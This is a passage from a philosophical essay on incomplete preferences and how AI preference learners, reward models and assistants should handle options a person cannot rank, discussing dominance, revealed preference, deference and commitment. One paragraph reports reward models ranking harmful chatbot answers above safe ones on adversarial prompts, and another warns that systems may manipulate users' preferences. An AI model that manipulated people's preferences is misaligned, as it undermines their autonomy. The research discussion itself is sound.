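The permissible weights give the same result for Ines, since the sweetened arrangement has a higher average total than the plain one at every permissible weight. At a weight of 0.4 on care, for example, the averages are 5.91 and 5.85. But if the program chooses after the toss, it may return A rather than B′ on heads and B rather than A′ on tails, since both outputs are acceptable on their own menus. It then ends up with the plain arrangement, just as it ended up with the dominated fortnight. Using one weight in both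 cases would prevent this.

### A gamble with no preferred prize

Lederman defends a weaker principle about outcomes, *Negative Dominance*, under which one gamble can be preferred to another only if some possible outcome of the first is preferred to some possible outcome of the second. This allows Ines to choose the sweetened arrangement, because it may give her A′, which she prefers to the A that the plain one may give her. An older and stricter principle, the *vagueness sure thing*, leaves two gambles unranked if we can pair off their equally likely outcomes so that each pair is unranked. It therefore does not allow Ines's choice, and Lederman notes that this puts it in conflict with stochastic dominance.

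Negative Dominance does rule out another attractive preference. In Lederman's example, a consumer can keep her present fruit or toss a coin. If she tosses it, she will either gain four apples and lose two oranges or gain four oranges and lose two apples. On average she gains one of each, which she would like, but she prefers neither possible result to what she has, so Negative Dominance rules out preferring the toss. Lederman argues that she has no reason to prefer it, since she will get only one of the two results.

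If care's weight can be anything from 0 to 1, the choice between a certain (4, 4) and a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) has the same structure. Harsanyi's premises favour the toss, as does every theory that represents a person by a set of utility functions and takes averages. But neither result of the toss is preferred to (4, 4), so Negative Dominance forbids preferring the toss. Lederman shows that if preferences have gaps of this kind, Negative Dominance is incompatible with the independence axiom, given his other assumptions. He gives up independence and proves that a theory with Negative Dominance and a weaker version of the axiom is consistent.

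Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance instead. They compare a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday to an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages only $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and holidays in proportion to their amounts would presumably choose the certain package. She might do so even if she didn't prefer it to either of the other packages. They think Negative Dominance gives too much importance to overall preferences between outcomes and too little to the considerations behind them.

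A third way to resolve the conflict is to deny that the gaps exist. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* takes this side. If Ines could rank every pair of schedules, Negative Dominance would follow from an ordinary, undisputed principle and would no longer conflict with independence.

The dispute matters less for a program that chooses repeatedly than for someone who chooses once. Suppose Ines faces the toss two weeks in a row and the scores add. Tossing both times gives her (20, 0), (10, 10) or (0, 20), and refusing both times gives her (8, 8). She prefers (10, 10) to (8, 8), so Negative Dominance no longer rules out preferring the tosses. Over 100 weeks, a program that always tosses is about 94% likely to do better for both her father and her work than one that always refuses. A designer could accept Negative Dominance for a single week and still have good reason to write a rule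 that always tosses.

### Where the further principles come from

A program that returns acceptable schedules thus needs at least two further principles. It must not carry out a plan when another available plan is better on some of Ines's priorities and at least as good on the rest. Nor may it choose a gamble when another gives her the same chances of better outcomes. These look like requirements of rationality, since they apply to anyone who has priorities. A designer can build them in without asking Ines how much her father's care is worth.

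Only the person herself can say whether a good week makes up for a bad one, or whether it matters to her that her father gets his turn. She may also have a view on the coin toss between a week for her father and a week for her work, which would help because philosophers disagree about whether rationality settles the question.

Neither source specifies a weight. A program that always uses 0.35 and one that always uses 0.48 both avoid the pump and the dominated fortnight, but they lead to different outcomes for Ines. Leaving each choice to her would not guarantee consistency. Benavoli and colleagues show that a person choosing between incomparable options at different times may choose at random and so reverse herself. If Ines picked B on Thursday and A on Friday, she would lose her lunchtime walk unless the program reminded her that A′ had been in her calendar first.

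## What a person's choices reveal about her priorities

Suppose the program has to infer what Ines wants from her choice of B on Thursday and A on Friday. It could fail in two ways. Her values might determine which schedules are acceptable without her choices revealing it. Or her values might contain no exact weight on her father's care, and the program might report one anyway because its method always produces a number. An estimate of 0.43 could result in either case, so the number alone doesn't show which failure occurred.

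Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) uses the example of Alice, who tries to learn Bob's preference by offering him a series of choices between two options. Unless she limits in advance which preferences she considers possible, she can't use his answers to learn anything about pairs she hasn't offered him. But if she considers only complete rankings, she will infer a complete ranking whether or not Bob has one.

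### One choice, three explanations

Wang imagines choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. If he chooses Lisbon, he may have preferred it from the start, or he may have found the two cities impossible to rank and picked one arbitrarily. He may also have found them impossible to rank at first, then thought about it until he preferred Lisbon. A system that learns from his choice cannot distinguish these cases, so it cannot reliably learn what he values, which Wang calls the *unreliability problem*.

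Ines's program should behave differently under each of the three explanations. If she chose B because she prefers it, the program should return B when the same menu comes up again. If she picked B arbitrarily, A would be just as acceptable next time. If she came to prefer B by thinking it over, the program should return B from now on, but it should not count the A it gave her last month as a mistake.

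Economists' standard theory of revealed preference does not account for arbitrary choices. If a shopper takes three apples and four oranges when she could have afforded five apples and two oranges, economists using the theory infer that she prefers the first bundle. This inference relies on the assumption that she has a complete ranking of bundles.

Wang also makes the stronger claim that choice behaviour alone can never clearly distinguish unranked options from equal or uncertain ones. This is true of a single choice, but an observer can do somewhat better with repeated choices.

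### Choosing the same pair many times

Suppose that each time Ines chooses, she gives her father's care a weight between 0.3 and 0.5, with every weight in that range equally likely. Jo always uses a weight of 0.4 but misjudges each schedule's total by a random amount. We can set the size of Jo's errors so that she chooses B over A exactly as often as Ines does. As before, A′ is schedule A with a lunchtime walk.

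| Choice | Ines (varying weight) | Jo (fixed weight, random errors) |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 77% | 77% |
| A over C | 63% | 69% |
| B over C | 100% | 89% |
| A′ over A | 100% | 56% |

Jo and Ines differ in the last row. Jo often misses the walk because it adds little to the total, while Ines never turns it down because A′ is better than A at every weight. Benavoli and colleagues point out that someone with several utility functions always gives the same answer when those functions all agree. So if Ines keeps reversing herself about A and B but never about A′ and A, general carelessness is a poor explanation.

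Kim, unlike Ines, has an exact weight of 0.4 but cannot apply it steadily, using anything from 0.3 to 0.5. Kim chooses each schedule exactly as often as Ines does, but B is the best schedule for Kim and every choice of A is a mistake, while both schedules are acceptable for Ines. So however many choices an observer sees, he can't tell from them alone whether a person has one hidden ranking or several permissible ones.

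Her own view of the reversals is a different kind of evidence from the choices themselves. If the program shows her that she chose A on 23 of 100 occasions, she might call those choices slips or stand by all of them. Her answer doesn't prove anything about a hidden weight, but it bears on which choices have authority for her.

### What forced answers do to a learner

Benavoli and colleagues study what happens when a program assumes that a person has a complete ranking of her options and she doesn't. They use an *assistance game*, in which the program learns the person's utility from her stated preferences and tries to maximise it. When the program has found a possible improvement on the current arrangement, it can make the change at once, do nothing, or leave the decision to her.

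Letting the person decide does no harm if she never makes mistakes, because she will choose whatever is better for her. If she sometimes makes mistakes and the program has no uncertainty about her utility, letting her decide can only make things worse, so the program never does it. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences each, a learner that kept a single best estimate of the person's utility never let her decide, while three others that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

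Benavoli and colleagues consider a person with two utility functions who must choose between two options she can't compare. She chooses by weighting the two functions, and the weight varies from one answer to the next. A learner that assumes one utility function will interpret her answers as one ranking plus random errors, with larger errors where the two functions conflict, even though she has made no mistakes. A learner that treats her as error-prone and is also certain of her utility will never defer to her.

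For example, suppose the program assigns Ines a weight of 0.4 with certainty. B then totals 6 and A totals 5.7. If the program asks her, she will choose A 23% of the time, so asking has an expected total of about 5.93. The program therefore returns B without asking. But if A and B are unranked, she would have lost nothing by choosing A.

Benavoli and colleagues' remedy is to let the person say that two options are incomparable, and to have the program learn several utility functions instead of one. They prove that if she makes no real mistakes, handing the decision to her is then never dominated by acting or by doing nothing. This is a modest guarantee, because an undominated action is only one that the program has no clear reason to avoid. If she does make mistakes and the program is certain of her utilities, handing her the decision is still dominated.

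The same problem affects the data that companies use to train language models, because annotators have to pick one answer from each pair. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current alignment procedures are "flawed from the start". They are right that the data lack something, but the harm depends on how often people face options they can't compare.

### Experiments on gaps in preferences

Several economists have tried to measure this, mostly with gambles for money. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, found that about half of their participants made choices that no model with both complete preferences and *certainty independence* could explain. Certainty independence is the independence axiom limited to mixtures with a sure prize.

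In a 2015 working paper, Cettolin and Riedl attributed a similar pattern, also in about half of the participants, to incomplete preferences, after ruling out mistakes, regret aversion and distorted probabilities. But a person with a complete ranking can also violate certainty independence, for example because she likes to spread her risk by leaving a choice to chance. So the first experiment counts against an ordinary complete ranking for many participants, but doesn't show on its own that their rankings were incomplete. The published paper adds a second experiment to distinguish people with incomplete rankings from those who have a complete ranking but like to leave choices to chance.

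Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let participants directly report gaps in their preferences. About 40% did so, though not often. When participants had to choose, they were less consistent and reversed their preferences more. Nielsen and Rigotti also found indirect signs of gaps in up to 98% of participants. I trust the lower figure more as a count of people who recognise a gap, since behaviour that suggests one can have other causes.

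*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) compared people who had to choose with people who could put off choosing. Most of those who sometimes deferred departed from the standard model because they hesitated, not because their choices were inconsistent. A model with transitive but incomplete preferences fitted most of them better than a complete ranking did. People who had to choose were less consistent at first, but the difference seemed to shrink during the experiment. They may have learned their preferences by thinking about them, without getting new information. This resembles Wang's third explanation and suggests that some gaps close with enough practice.

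A related experiment found more evidence of stable preferences. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) also used forced and free choices, and found that nearly 60% of participants fitted some stable set of preferences. But these could include ties or gaps, so we can't tell from this figure how many participants had a complete ranking.

The newest evidence also challenges the idea of permissible weights. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports that gaps and circular preferences appear together in its data on choice under uncertainty. Theories that represent a person by several utility functions allow gaps but not circular preferences, and theories based on regret allow the reverse. A model that allows both is coherent, but nobody has yet tested one against data. If Ines were like these participants, no range of weights would describe her, because a range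 can never rank three schedules in a circle.

Even a person who chooses consistently may give different answers when the question takes a different form. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes psychologists' comparisons of two ways of asking about preferences. In the first, the person chooses between two options. In the second, called *matching*, she fills in a missing score so that the options are equally good. For instance, the program could show Ines one week that scores 9 for care and 2 for work, and another that scores 6 for care, and ask what work score would make the second week as good as the first. If she says 7, she should choose the second week when its work score is 9. But the two methods give systematically different preferences, so she may well choose the first week.

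Some researchers avoid the conflict by defining preferences through choices alone. This restores a complete ranking and simplifies the mathematics, but it doesn't explain why Ines's choices should have more authority than her considered answer to the matching question.

### Moral trade-offs within a sitting and over two weeks

Most of these experiments used money, which provides a common unit. Two others come closer to Ines's conflict because they concern moral values. In 2022, Guzmán and colleagues published a study of a wartime dilemma in which sacrificing some civilians would save a larger number of soldiers. Participants could choose either extreme or a compromise, and the researchers varied how many lives each sacrifice would save. Many participants compromised, and their judgments were largely consistent with the axioms of rational choice.

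This is good evidence that people can trade one moral value against another in an orderly way, but weaker evidence that they have a lasting hidden ranking. Guzmán and colleagues propose that the mind builds a temporary ordering for each situation. Ines could build one on Monday with her father in mind and another on Tuesday with a deadline in mind, and her answers within each day would be perfectly consistent.

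Boerstler and colleagues tested in 2024 whether people's choices are stable over time. They asked the same participants, in ten sessions over two weeks, which of two patients should receive a kidney. For controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10 to 18% of the time on average. They were more likely to do so when they found the decision difficult or took longer to make it.

Most answers therefore stayed the same when questions were repeated, and anyone who doubts that people have moral preferences at all needs to explain why. The answers that changed fit several explanations, because even people with one exact ranking would waver most, and take longer, over patients they ranked almost equally. A program that asked each question only once would not detect these changes.

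### Answering from different priorities

Ines's answers may change for a reason the program doesn't record. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines *hidden context* as anything that affects a person's answers but is missing from the learner's data. Its examples include the day of the week, the identity of the annotator, and which of several objectives the annotator had in mind.

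The usual way to learn from comparisons is to give each option a score and assume that the larger the gap between two scores, the more often people choose the higher one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context and the learner has plenty of data on every pair, this method ranks options by their Borda count, which is how often each option wins against the others on average.

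Suppose the program asks Ines about every pair of her four schedules many times. She answers each question with only one priority in mind, and each priority comes to mind equally often. The program therefore learns the Borda ranking of her schedules, which puts C first, although B is better than C at every weight in her permissible range. C's lead also depends on her answers to questions about D, a schedule she has no reason to choose.

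The timing of the questions also affects which option ranks first. If Ines is thinking about work when she answers five of the seven questions and about her father when she answers the other two, B ranks first. If the program sends its questions only at weekends, when she is thinking about her father, A ranks first. Either result can occur without Ines or the company having decided that one priority matters more.

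More data will not generally solve this. We might want the program to learn each schedule's average score over all contexts, but Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even the order of these averages from comparisons alone. In Ines's table, for example, lowering B's work score from 9 to 6.5 changes none of her answers but moves the highest average from B to C. The program gets the same answers in both cases, so it must be wrong about the highest average in one of them.

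If hidden context moves every option's value up or down in the same random way, the learned order still matches the order of the averages. This might be true of passing moods, but it isn't true of Ines's priorities, because A scores anywhere from 2 to 9 depending on which priority she has in mind, while C stays between 4 and 7.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. They tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The learner's input didn't include which criterion was used for each comparison. They measured how much of the variation in scores the visible text could explain.

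| Training data | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both together | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The figure was lowest in both versions when the researchers combined the objectives, so the method detects that something is missing but can't identify what. A wide spread for schedule A could mean that Ines judges it by different priorities on different days, or only that she finds it hard to assess.

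The same experiment shows that merging two objectives into one score can lead a model to rank harmful answers above safe ones more often. Siththaranjan and colleagues used prompts that others had designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of the prompts, while a model trained on both objectives did so for 25.1%. Ranking answers by the low end of their spread of scores reduced the rate to 13.4% in the better of the two versions. This is similar to judging Ines's schedules by their worst score, which would favour C. That method may suit a chatbot that must avoid harm, but Ines would still have to endorse it, as she would any other formula.

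### Discretion when principles conflict

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how annotators deal with conflicting principles. They use *alignment discretion* to mean an annotator's freedom to decide which of two outputs is better. They took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had the language model GPT-4o judge which answer, if either, each principle favoured in the Anthropic dataset's harmlessness comparisons and in PKU, a second safety dataset.

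Principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of the pairs. In the rest, either every principle that favoured an answer favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either. More surprisingly, when the principles favoured one answer, human annotators still chose the other in 28.9% of cases in the Anthropic data and 14.4% in PKU. This is like choosing D over C, and Buyl and colleagues call it arbitrary.

That seems too harsh, because an annotator may have cared about something outside the 21 principles, or GPT-4o may have misjudged what a principle implied. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that relying on GPT-4o is a limitation. GPT-4o's own choices went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, which is expected, since it also defined the consensus.

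For pairs on which principles conflicted, Buyl and colleagues counted how often each principle won and used the results to rank the principles, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results. In the Anthropic data, human annotators gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and little to being helpful or protecting free speech. No principle always won, so a strict order of principles cannot fully describe the data. The result is still compatible with exact weights, because a principle with a large weight can lose when the options differ little on it.

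The researchers then compared rankings by counting how many pairs of principles came out in opposite orders. The models they trained to predict human preferences differed from the annotators on 14 to 21% of pairs. The language models they then trained with those predictors differed on 44 to 71% in the Anthropic data and 48 to 52% in the PKU data. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two commercial models from 2024, differed on 35 and 37% in the Anthropic data. So even when a predictor captures how people resolve conflicts between principles, a language model trained with it may resolve them differently.

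These figures are weaker evidence about any one person. Each dataset combines many annotators, so a 60% win rate for a principle could mean that everyone favors it 60% of the time or that 60% of people always favor it. Wang adds that conflicts between principles, like conflicts between objectives, don't show that the options are unranked.

Counting wins can also mislead when there is only one person. Suppose Ines chooses with weights drawn evenly from her range. Over the pairs A–B, A–C and A–D, where care and work favor different options, care wins 62% of the time, so it appears to outrank work. If we leave out A–D, care wins only 43% of the time and work appears to outrank care, even though her values haven't changed.

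### Adding a "cannot compare" answer

Wang doubts that the form could be improved by letting people say when they can't compare two options. It would need separate answers for "equally good" and "incommensurable", and most people have never encountered the concept of incommensurability. Distinguishing it from indifference or uncertainty takes careful philosophical work. Researchers could train a small group of experts to make the distinction, but the experts' values might not represent anyone else's.

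The worry about representation doesn't apply to Ines, because her program has to represent only her. She also doesn't need to master the concept, because the program can run the small-improvement test by asking her two ordinary questions, first about A and B and later about A′ and B, and accept "I can't say" as an answer to either.

Uncertainty is harder to exclude. Benavoli and colleagues distinguish a person whose utility functions conflict from one who has a single function but can't detect small differences in it. Both might answer "I can't say" about A and B, and again about A′ and B. Larger improvements would help, since the second person should notice them sooner, but nobody knows in advance how large a difference Ines can detect between time with her father and progress at work. People might also answer "I can't say" to avoid thinking. The participants in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment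 used that answer infrequently, which is somewhat reassuring, but an annotator with hundreds of pairs to compare might be more tempted.

A program can learn from such answers. In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues, a chooser with two hidden utility functions could pick more than one option from a menu. From 100 of these choices, the program recovered both functions, except for changes of scale that don't affect how each function ranks the options. If Ines answered this way, the two functions the program found could be her totals at weights of 0.3 and 0.5 rather than two of her priorities, because she leaves a pair unranked exactly when those two totals rank it differently.

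Even a few answers can improve on forced choices. Suppose work and health are known to share the remaining weight equally, and Ines says that A is better than D but she can't compare A with B or with C. The first answer puts her whole range above 0.25. The other two show that it extends from below 0.375 to above 0.455. If she had been forced to choose, she might have picked B over A and A over C. The program would then have placed her weight between 0.375 and 0.455, and it would never have given her schedule A in a week when B was available.

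## Handing the choice back, or settling it for the person

Suppose Ines answers "I can't say" whenever that is true, and her program correctly learns that she ranks neither A nor B above the other. She still needs a schedule by Monday. The program can pick one or hand the choice back to her, which is called *deference*. Deference is worth interrupting Ines only if she can do something with the choice that the program can't, even if it looks safe because nobody can then complain that a program chose between her father and her job.

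### Commitment

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang doubts that any government could stop machines from making choices for people, and would rather make such machines safe. She proposes that designers build them to recognise when two options are on a par, which she considers a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. At that point, she writes in a line that Wang quotes, "a machine should halt its processing and await human input".

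A coin toss would be quicker. Chang distinguishes *intrinsic* grounds for tossing a coin, which concern how the options relate to each other, from *extrinsic* grounds such as saving time. She thinks uncertainty, incomparability and vagueness all give intrinsic permission to choose at random, but parity never does. So even if Ines may rationally choose either schedule, it doesn't follow that her program may pick one at random.

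The coin toss leaves out Ines's own part in the choice. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a February 2025 talk in which Chang said that people facing a hard choice either *commit* or *drift*. When you commit, you put yourself behind a feature of one option, which makes that option more valuable. If Tom, Dick and Harry are on a par as partners, committing to Harry makes him the best person for you to spend your life with. If you drift into a life with Harry instead, you choose him intentionally but without committing, and he stays on a par with the other two.

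A sceptic will say that Ines's commitment to A is no better than a coin toss, because if her reasons ran out before she committed, nothing made A the right schedule to commit to. Chang can accept this and reply that the commitment has a different effect. It is supposed to give Ines a new and lasting reason to care about her father's week, which a coin toss would not. Whether an act of will can create a reason is disputed, but people treat promises and vocations roughly as if it can.

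Whether Ines committed to an option or drifted into it affects what the program should record. Her permissible weights on her father's care run from 0.3 to 0.5, and A beats B only above about 0.455. If she commits to A, the obvious way to record this is to drop the lower weights. But A beats C at every weight above 0.375, so the program would then also stop treating A and C as a hard choice, although Ines has never considered that pair. Her range should stay the same if she only drifted into A, or if she committed to her father just for this week because it is his birthday. She presses the same button in all three cases, so a program that follows Chang's proposal has to ask what she meant as well as what she chose.

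### A limit on decision-making AI

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, accepts Chang's theory but is more pessimistic, concluding that AI cannot resolve hard choices even in principle. Machine learning needs an objective function, which gives each outcome a single score, and single scores can't represent two options on a par.

Stuart Russell proposes that a machine should start out uncertain about what a person values and learn it by watching her choices. Goodman replies that her preferences may be undetermined until she chooses, because she generates some of her reasons in choosing. He cites the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who found that people often construct preferences while answering questions about them.

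Goodman's main example is a hiring program that must treat men and women fairly. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness for such programs, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three attractive conditions generally cannot all hold at once. Goodman thinks some of these definitions are on a par, so people have to commit to one before they build the system. He calls leaving that commitment to AI "unconscionable".

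The example supports a narrower limit than the one Goodman states. Once a company has committed to a definition, the program can apply it to thousands of candidates, but if Chang is right, the program can't make the commitment itself. A single number also isn't the only way to represent a person's values, since a set of permissible weights can leave A and B unranked. The set still doesn't determine which to choose, so that part of his argument holds.

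Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) agree that robots cannot create reasons by an act of will. They also doubt that designers or users can always supply the missing reasons when a robot operates on its own. Their doubt applies if Ines makes a commitment in January and the program uses it in June on a menu she never imagined.

Chang's response to the limit is to redesign the machines. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project she leads, which uses simplified "toy" models and is funded by a British government grant for AI safety. The team includes the roboticist Nick Hawes, the philosopher and logician Kit Fine, and Sian Gooding of DeepMind. In one strand, on recruitment, a rule-based program would flag a hard choice between candidates, and a hiring committee would say what matters most, which would change how the program handles later cases. In another, a prototype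 app built on language models would walk a person through the values at stake in a hard choice and ask for possible commitments. A separate early-stage project, led by Goodman, would build personalised algorithms for senior military commanders.

These are plans and prototypes, so they don't yet show that a program can reliably recognise hard choices, or that people commit rather than drift when it hands those choices back to them.

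### When nobody can or wants to answer

Handing the choice back works best when the person is available, has time and wants to decide. A person in a self-driving car often meets none of these conditions. One journey may involve many hard trade-offs between speed, comfort and risk, and Wang points out that handing all of them to the driver would defeat the purpose of the car and create severe hazards. He thinks the same is probably true of algorithmic trading, healthcare and military uses.

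Chang can use her distinction to answer this. If waiting would cause a crash, the car has an extrinsic reason not to wait, so it may pick at random among the acceptable manoeuvres. But this makes the instruction to halt much weaker, because saving time is also a reason not to wait, and nearly every user of automation has it to some degree. People could also commit to a policy in advance, such as preferring a smoother ride to a faster one, and the car would then never hand back a particular choice.

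Now suppose Ines has plenty of time but bought the program because planning on Sunday nights exhausted her. She told it not to ask. Asking her to choose between A and B anyway may respect her as the author of her life, but it ignores the one decision she has clearly made. On Chang's account her decision isn't irrational, since people may drift. Goodman is harsher about drifting and cites Hannah Arendt on people who went along with the Nazis without conviction. He limits the charge to cases with high ethical stakes, which a week's calendar rarely involves.

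Ines's instruction could also be a commitment to a policy of not agonising over her calendar, and Chang gives no reason why a person couldn't commit to that. But the instruction settles only that the program should choose, not how it should break the tie, so whoever writes the tie-break could still favour her work in every close week.

An unconscious patient can't say which treatment he wants. If the treatments are on a par for him, a machine that waits for him to commit to one has in effect chosen to leave him untreated. It therefore needs some method of choosing for him instead of deferring to him.

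### Wang's objections and Chang's reply

Wang agrees with Chang that current AI overlooks hard choices, but he has several objections to her remedy. He says she doesn't specify which kind of AI she means, although a language model that advises people is very different from an algorithm that steers a car. He also says she assumes that aligned machines must face hard choices because people do, although nobody asks this of ordinary software.

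Wang's last objection is that Chang defines hard choices by the reasons a person has, while algorithms don't respond to reasons. A driver who refuses to risk killing a pedestrian to save time is responding to a reason. A well-designed car may also avoid that risk every time, but in Wang's view it only ranks the safe route first.

The project's plans partly answer the complaint about vagueness by describing a rule-based hiring program and an app that uses language models. The objection about reasons seems less damaging than Wang suggests, because in Chang's design a program detects that a choice is hard and a person then responds to the reasons. Wang's proposal, a set of reward models that must agree, would also detect hard choices without responding to reasons.

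The comparison with ordinary software is a more serious objection. Chang gives her best reply in *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell. The interviewer suggested that AI which ignores hard choices would go wrong only in those cases and do well in all the easy ones. Chang asked him to think of well-meaning parents who decide that their child should become a doctor, marry a particular person and move to a particular city. None of these choices need be bad. But a child who always obeyed would become the version of himself that his parents wanted, and would give up some of his agency.

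This explains how a program could return an acceptable schedule every week and still serve Ines badly over ten years. It also explains why older software was less worrying, since sorting e-mail does little to settle who anyone becomes. The analogy is weaker for trivial choices. Wang expects Chang to object even to tossing a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona, but Wang disagrees. The analogy is also weaker when the person chose the delegate. Ines can change the program's settings or cancel it, whereas children don't choose their parents. If she had set the tie-break herself, following it would be less like obeying her parents and more like keeping a resolution.

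### When to ask

Even a program that defers only on important choices needs a rule for deciding which ones are important enough. Asking takes up Ines's time and attention, which also matter to her. Suppose that being interrupted is as bad for her as losing 0.1 points from the week's total. Suppose also that, if the program asks, she settles on a weight and takes whichever schedule is better at that weight.

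| Weight she settles on | Return B without asking | Ask her first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 | 5.9 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6.15 |

Asking is better only if she would settle on a weight above about 0.473. Since her permissible weights lie on both sides of that figure, asking and not asking are unranked. The program could ask whether she wants to be asked, but that is an interruption too. If each interruption takes 0.3 points from her instead, the program should return B without asking, because that is better at every permissible weight. So whether to defer depends on an exchange rate between her attention and the quality of her week, the kind of number deference was supposed to make unnecessary.

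The table counts only the schedule she ends up with. Chang would add that asking gives Ines the chance to commit, which has value whatever she chooses. That seems right, but the program would then have to weigh this value against her tiredness on a Sunday night.

Stakes are not a simple guide to when the program should ask, either. Goodman stresses that big choices are often easy and small ones sometimes hard, and that nothing identifies the hard ones in advance. A sensible program might ignore small conflicts and ask Ines about large ones, but it would need a threshold for "large", and she may not have one in mind.

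Asking Ines only occasionally, and about policies instead of individual schedules, takes less of her time. She could decide once a year how to settle weeks when the options are close, or say that she wants to hear about any week in which her father would score below 5. A few answers like these would cover hundreds of schedules. She would still have to make the trade-off, but she could choose when, and she could correct the policy if it produced a week she disliked.

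### Predicting her choice

If asking Ines is burdensome, the program could try to predict what she would say. Its prediction would be right if it matched the choice she would have reached herself. This works well for ordinary preferences. A friend who knows you hate aniseed can order for you, and gets it right if you would have picked the same dish.

Hard choices are different, because her decision might have created the answer. Cheng reports Chang's view that a machine may predict how a person would commit, but that if she never commits, the machine's values and hers diverge.

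A predicted commitment may be good enough for choosing a schedule, but the program shouldn't use it to revise its picture of Ines's values. Suppose the program correctly predicts that she would commit to A, and returns A. A isn't better than B for her, because she never made the commitment that would have made it better. But A was acceptable anyway, so that week's schedule is no worse for the missing commitment. If the program recorded the predicted commitment as a real one and narrowed her range of weights, however, it would stop asking about A and C because of something she never did.

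There may be no fact about what she would have chosen. If Ines is equally likely to settle on any weight in her range, she chooses B over A 77% of the time. A program designed to predict her choice correctly as often as possible will predict B every week. It will be right 77% of the time, and no program can do better without knowing more about the particular week. But if the same menu came up every week for a year, Ines would choose A in about 12 weeks, and the program would never give it to her. Choosing at random in the same proportions would bring the year's mix of A and B closer to hers on average, but it would match her choice in only about 65% of weeks.

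Medicine has the most developed version of this idea. When patients can't speak for themselves, doctors often ask relatives for a *substituted judgment*, the decision the patient would have made. David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2006 and found that surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences only about 68% of the time. Annette Rid and David Wendler later proposed a patient preference predictor, which would use the preferences of similar people to estimate what a patient wants.

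Nathaniel Sharadin compared this in 2018 to convicting a defendant on statistics about a group he belongs to. He argued that anyone who objects to that in court should also worry about it in medical decisions. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) proposed a version that depends much less on group statistics because it adapts a language model to the individual patient, using material such as his writing and records of his past decisions.

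Suppose Ines's father has had a severe stroke and can't communicate. Surgery might give him several more years, but he would depend on others for everything. He has always wanted as much time as possible with his daughter, but he has also always hated being dependent. A model trained on his letters might find one telling his brother that he would put up with any amount of help to see his grandchildren grow up. The letter would be evidence of a commitment he really made, and finding it would greatly help everyone involved.

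But the letters might show only that he cared deeply about both things, and the model could still report a 60% chance that he would choose surgery. That figure wouldn't describe anything he had decided, and on Chang's view it wouldn't make surgery better for him. This is a reason for the model to report separately whether it found evidence of a past decision or only estimated a new one. A relative's guess has the same limitation, so it is not preferable on this ground.

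Testing won't easily show whether an unconscious patient, whom nobody asked, had a preference. Researchers can check a predictor only against people who can still answer, and if Lichtenstein and Slovic are right, some of those people will form their preference in response to the question. A high score then shows only that the predictor anticipates what people say when asked.

If neither treatment goes against his values, choosing either does not wrong him in the way substituted judgment is meant to prevent. He could also have authorised his daughter or the model to decide while he was well. The choice would then have authority because he delegated it, even if the prediction behind it was wrong.

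### What she would endorse after reflection

A program might aim instead at what Ines would want after thinking harder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this as a partial solution to the problem of changing preferences. If someone's preferences change because she learned a fact or noticed a mistake in her reasoning, there is a good case for following the later ones. The program could model how she reasons and work out what she would come to prefer.

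They think the method fails when Ines's values change. People sometimes change what they care about on purpose, for example by practising an art so that they come to appreciate it, and sometimes their values drift. The new preferences are then no better informed than the old ones. Commitment, as Chang describes it, is a change of this kind. So if Ines reflects on A and B and learns nothing new, either she still ranks neither above the other, or she has committed herself while reflecting and the program is again predicting a commitment.

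Asking Ines afterwards has its own problem, because even if she says on Sunday that she is glad the program returned A, she might have been just as glad about B. Goodman cites research in which infants, like adults, changed their preferences after making a choice. If merely accepting a schedule has a similar effect, Ines will tend to endorse whichever week she gets. Asking her can still expose a bad week, since she would presumably not come to approve of D once she knew that C had been available, but it is much less useful for choosing between A and B.

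A program that follows her preferences as they change also has an incentive to change them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system that satisfies current preferences may shift or manipulate them.

### Making her ends more specific

The philosopher Henry Richardson proposed in 1990 that people often resolve conflicts between norms by *specifying* the norms rather than weighing or ranking them. They add detail about what a norm requires, when and for whom, until the conflict disappears. He later extended the idea to a person's final ends.

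Ines might decide that looking after her father means making sure he eats dinner every day with someone he knows. Suppose A and B both achieve this and C doesn't. Care no longer separates A from B, and since work and health count equally for her, B wins. Or she might decide that taking her work seriously means doing enough to keep her job, which A, B and C would all just allow. Work then no longer separates the options, and A wins on care and health.

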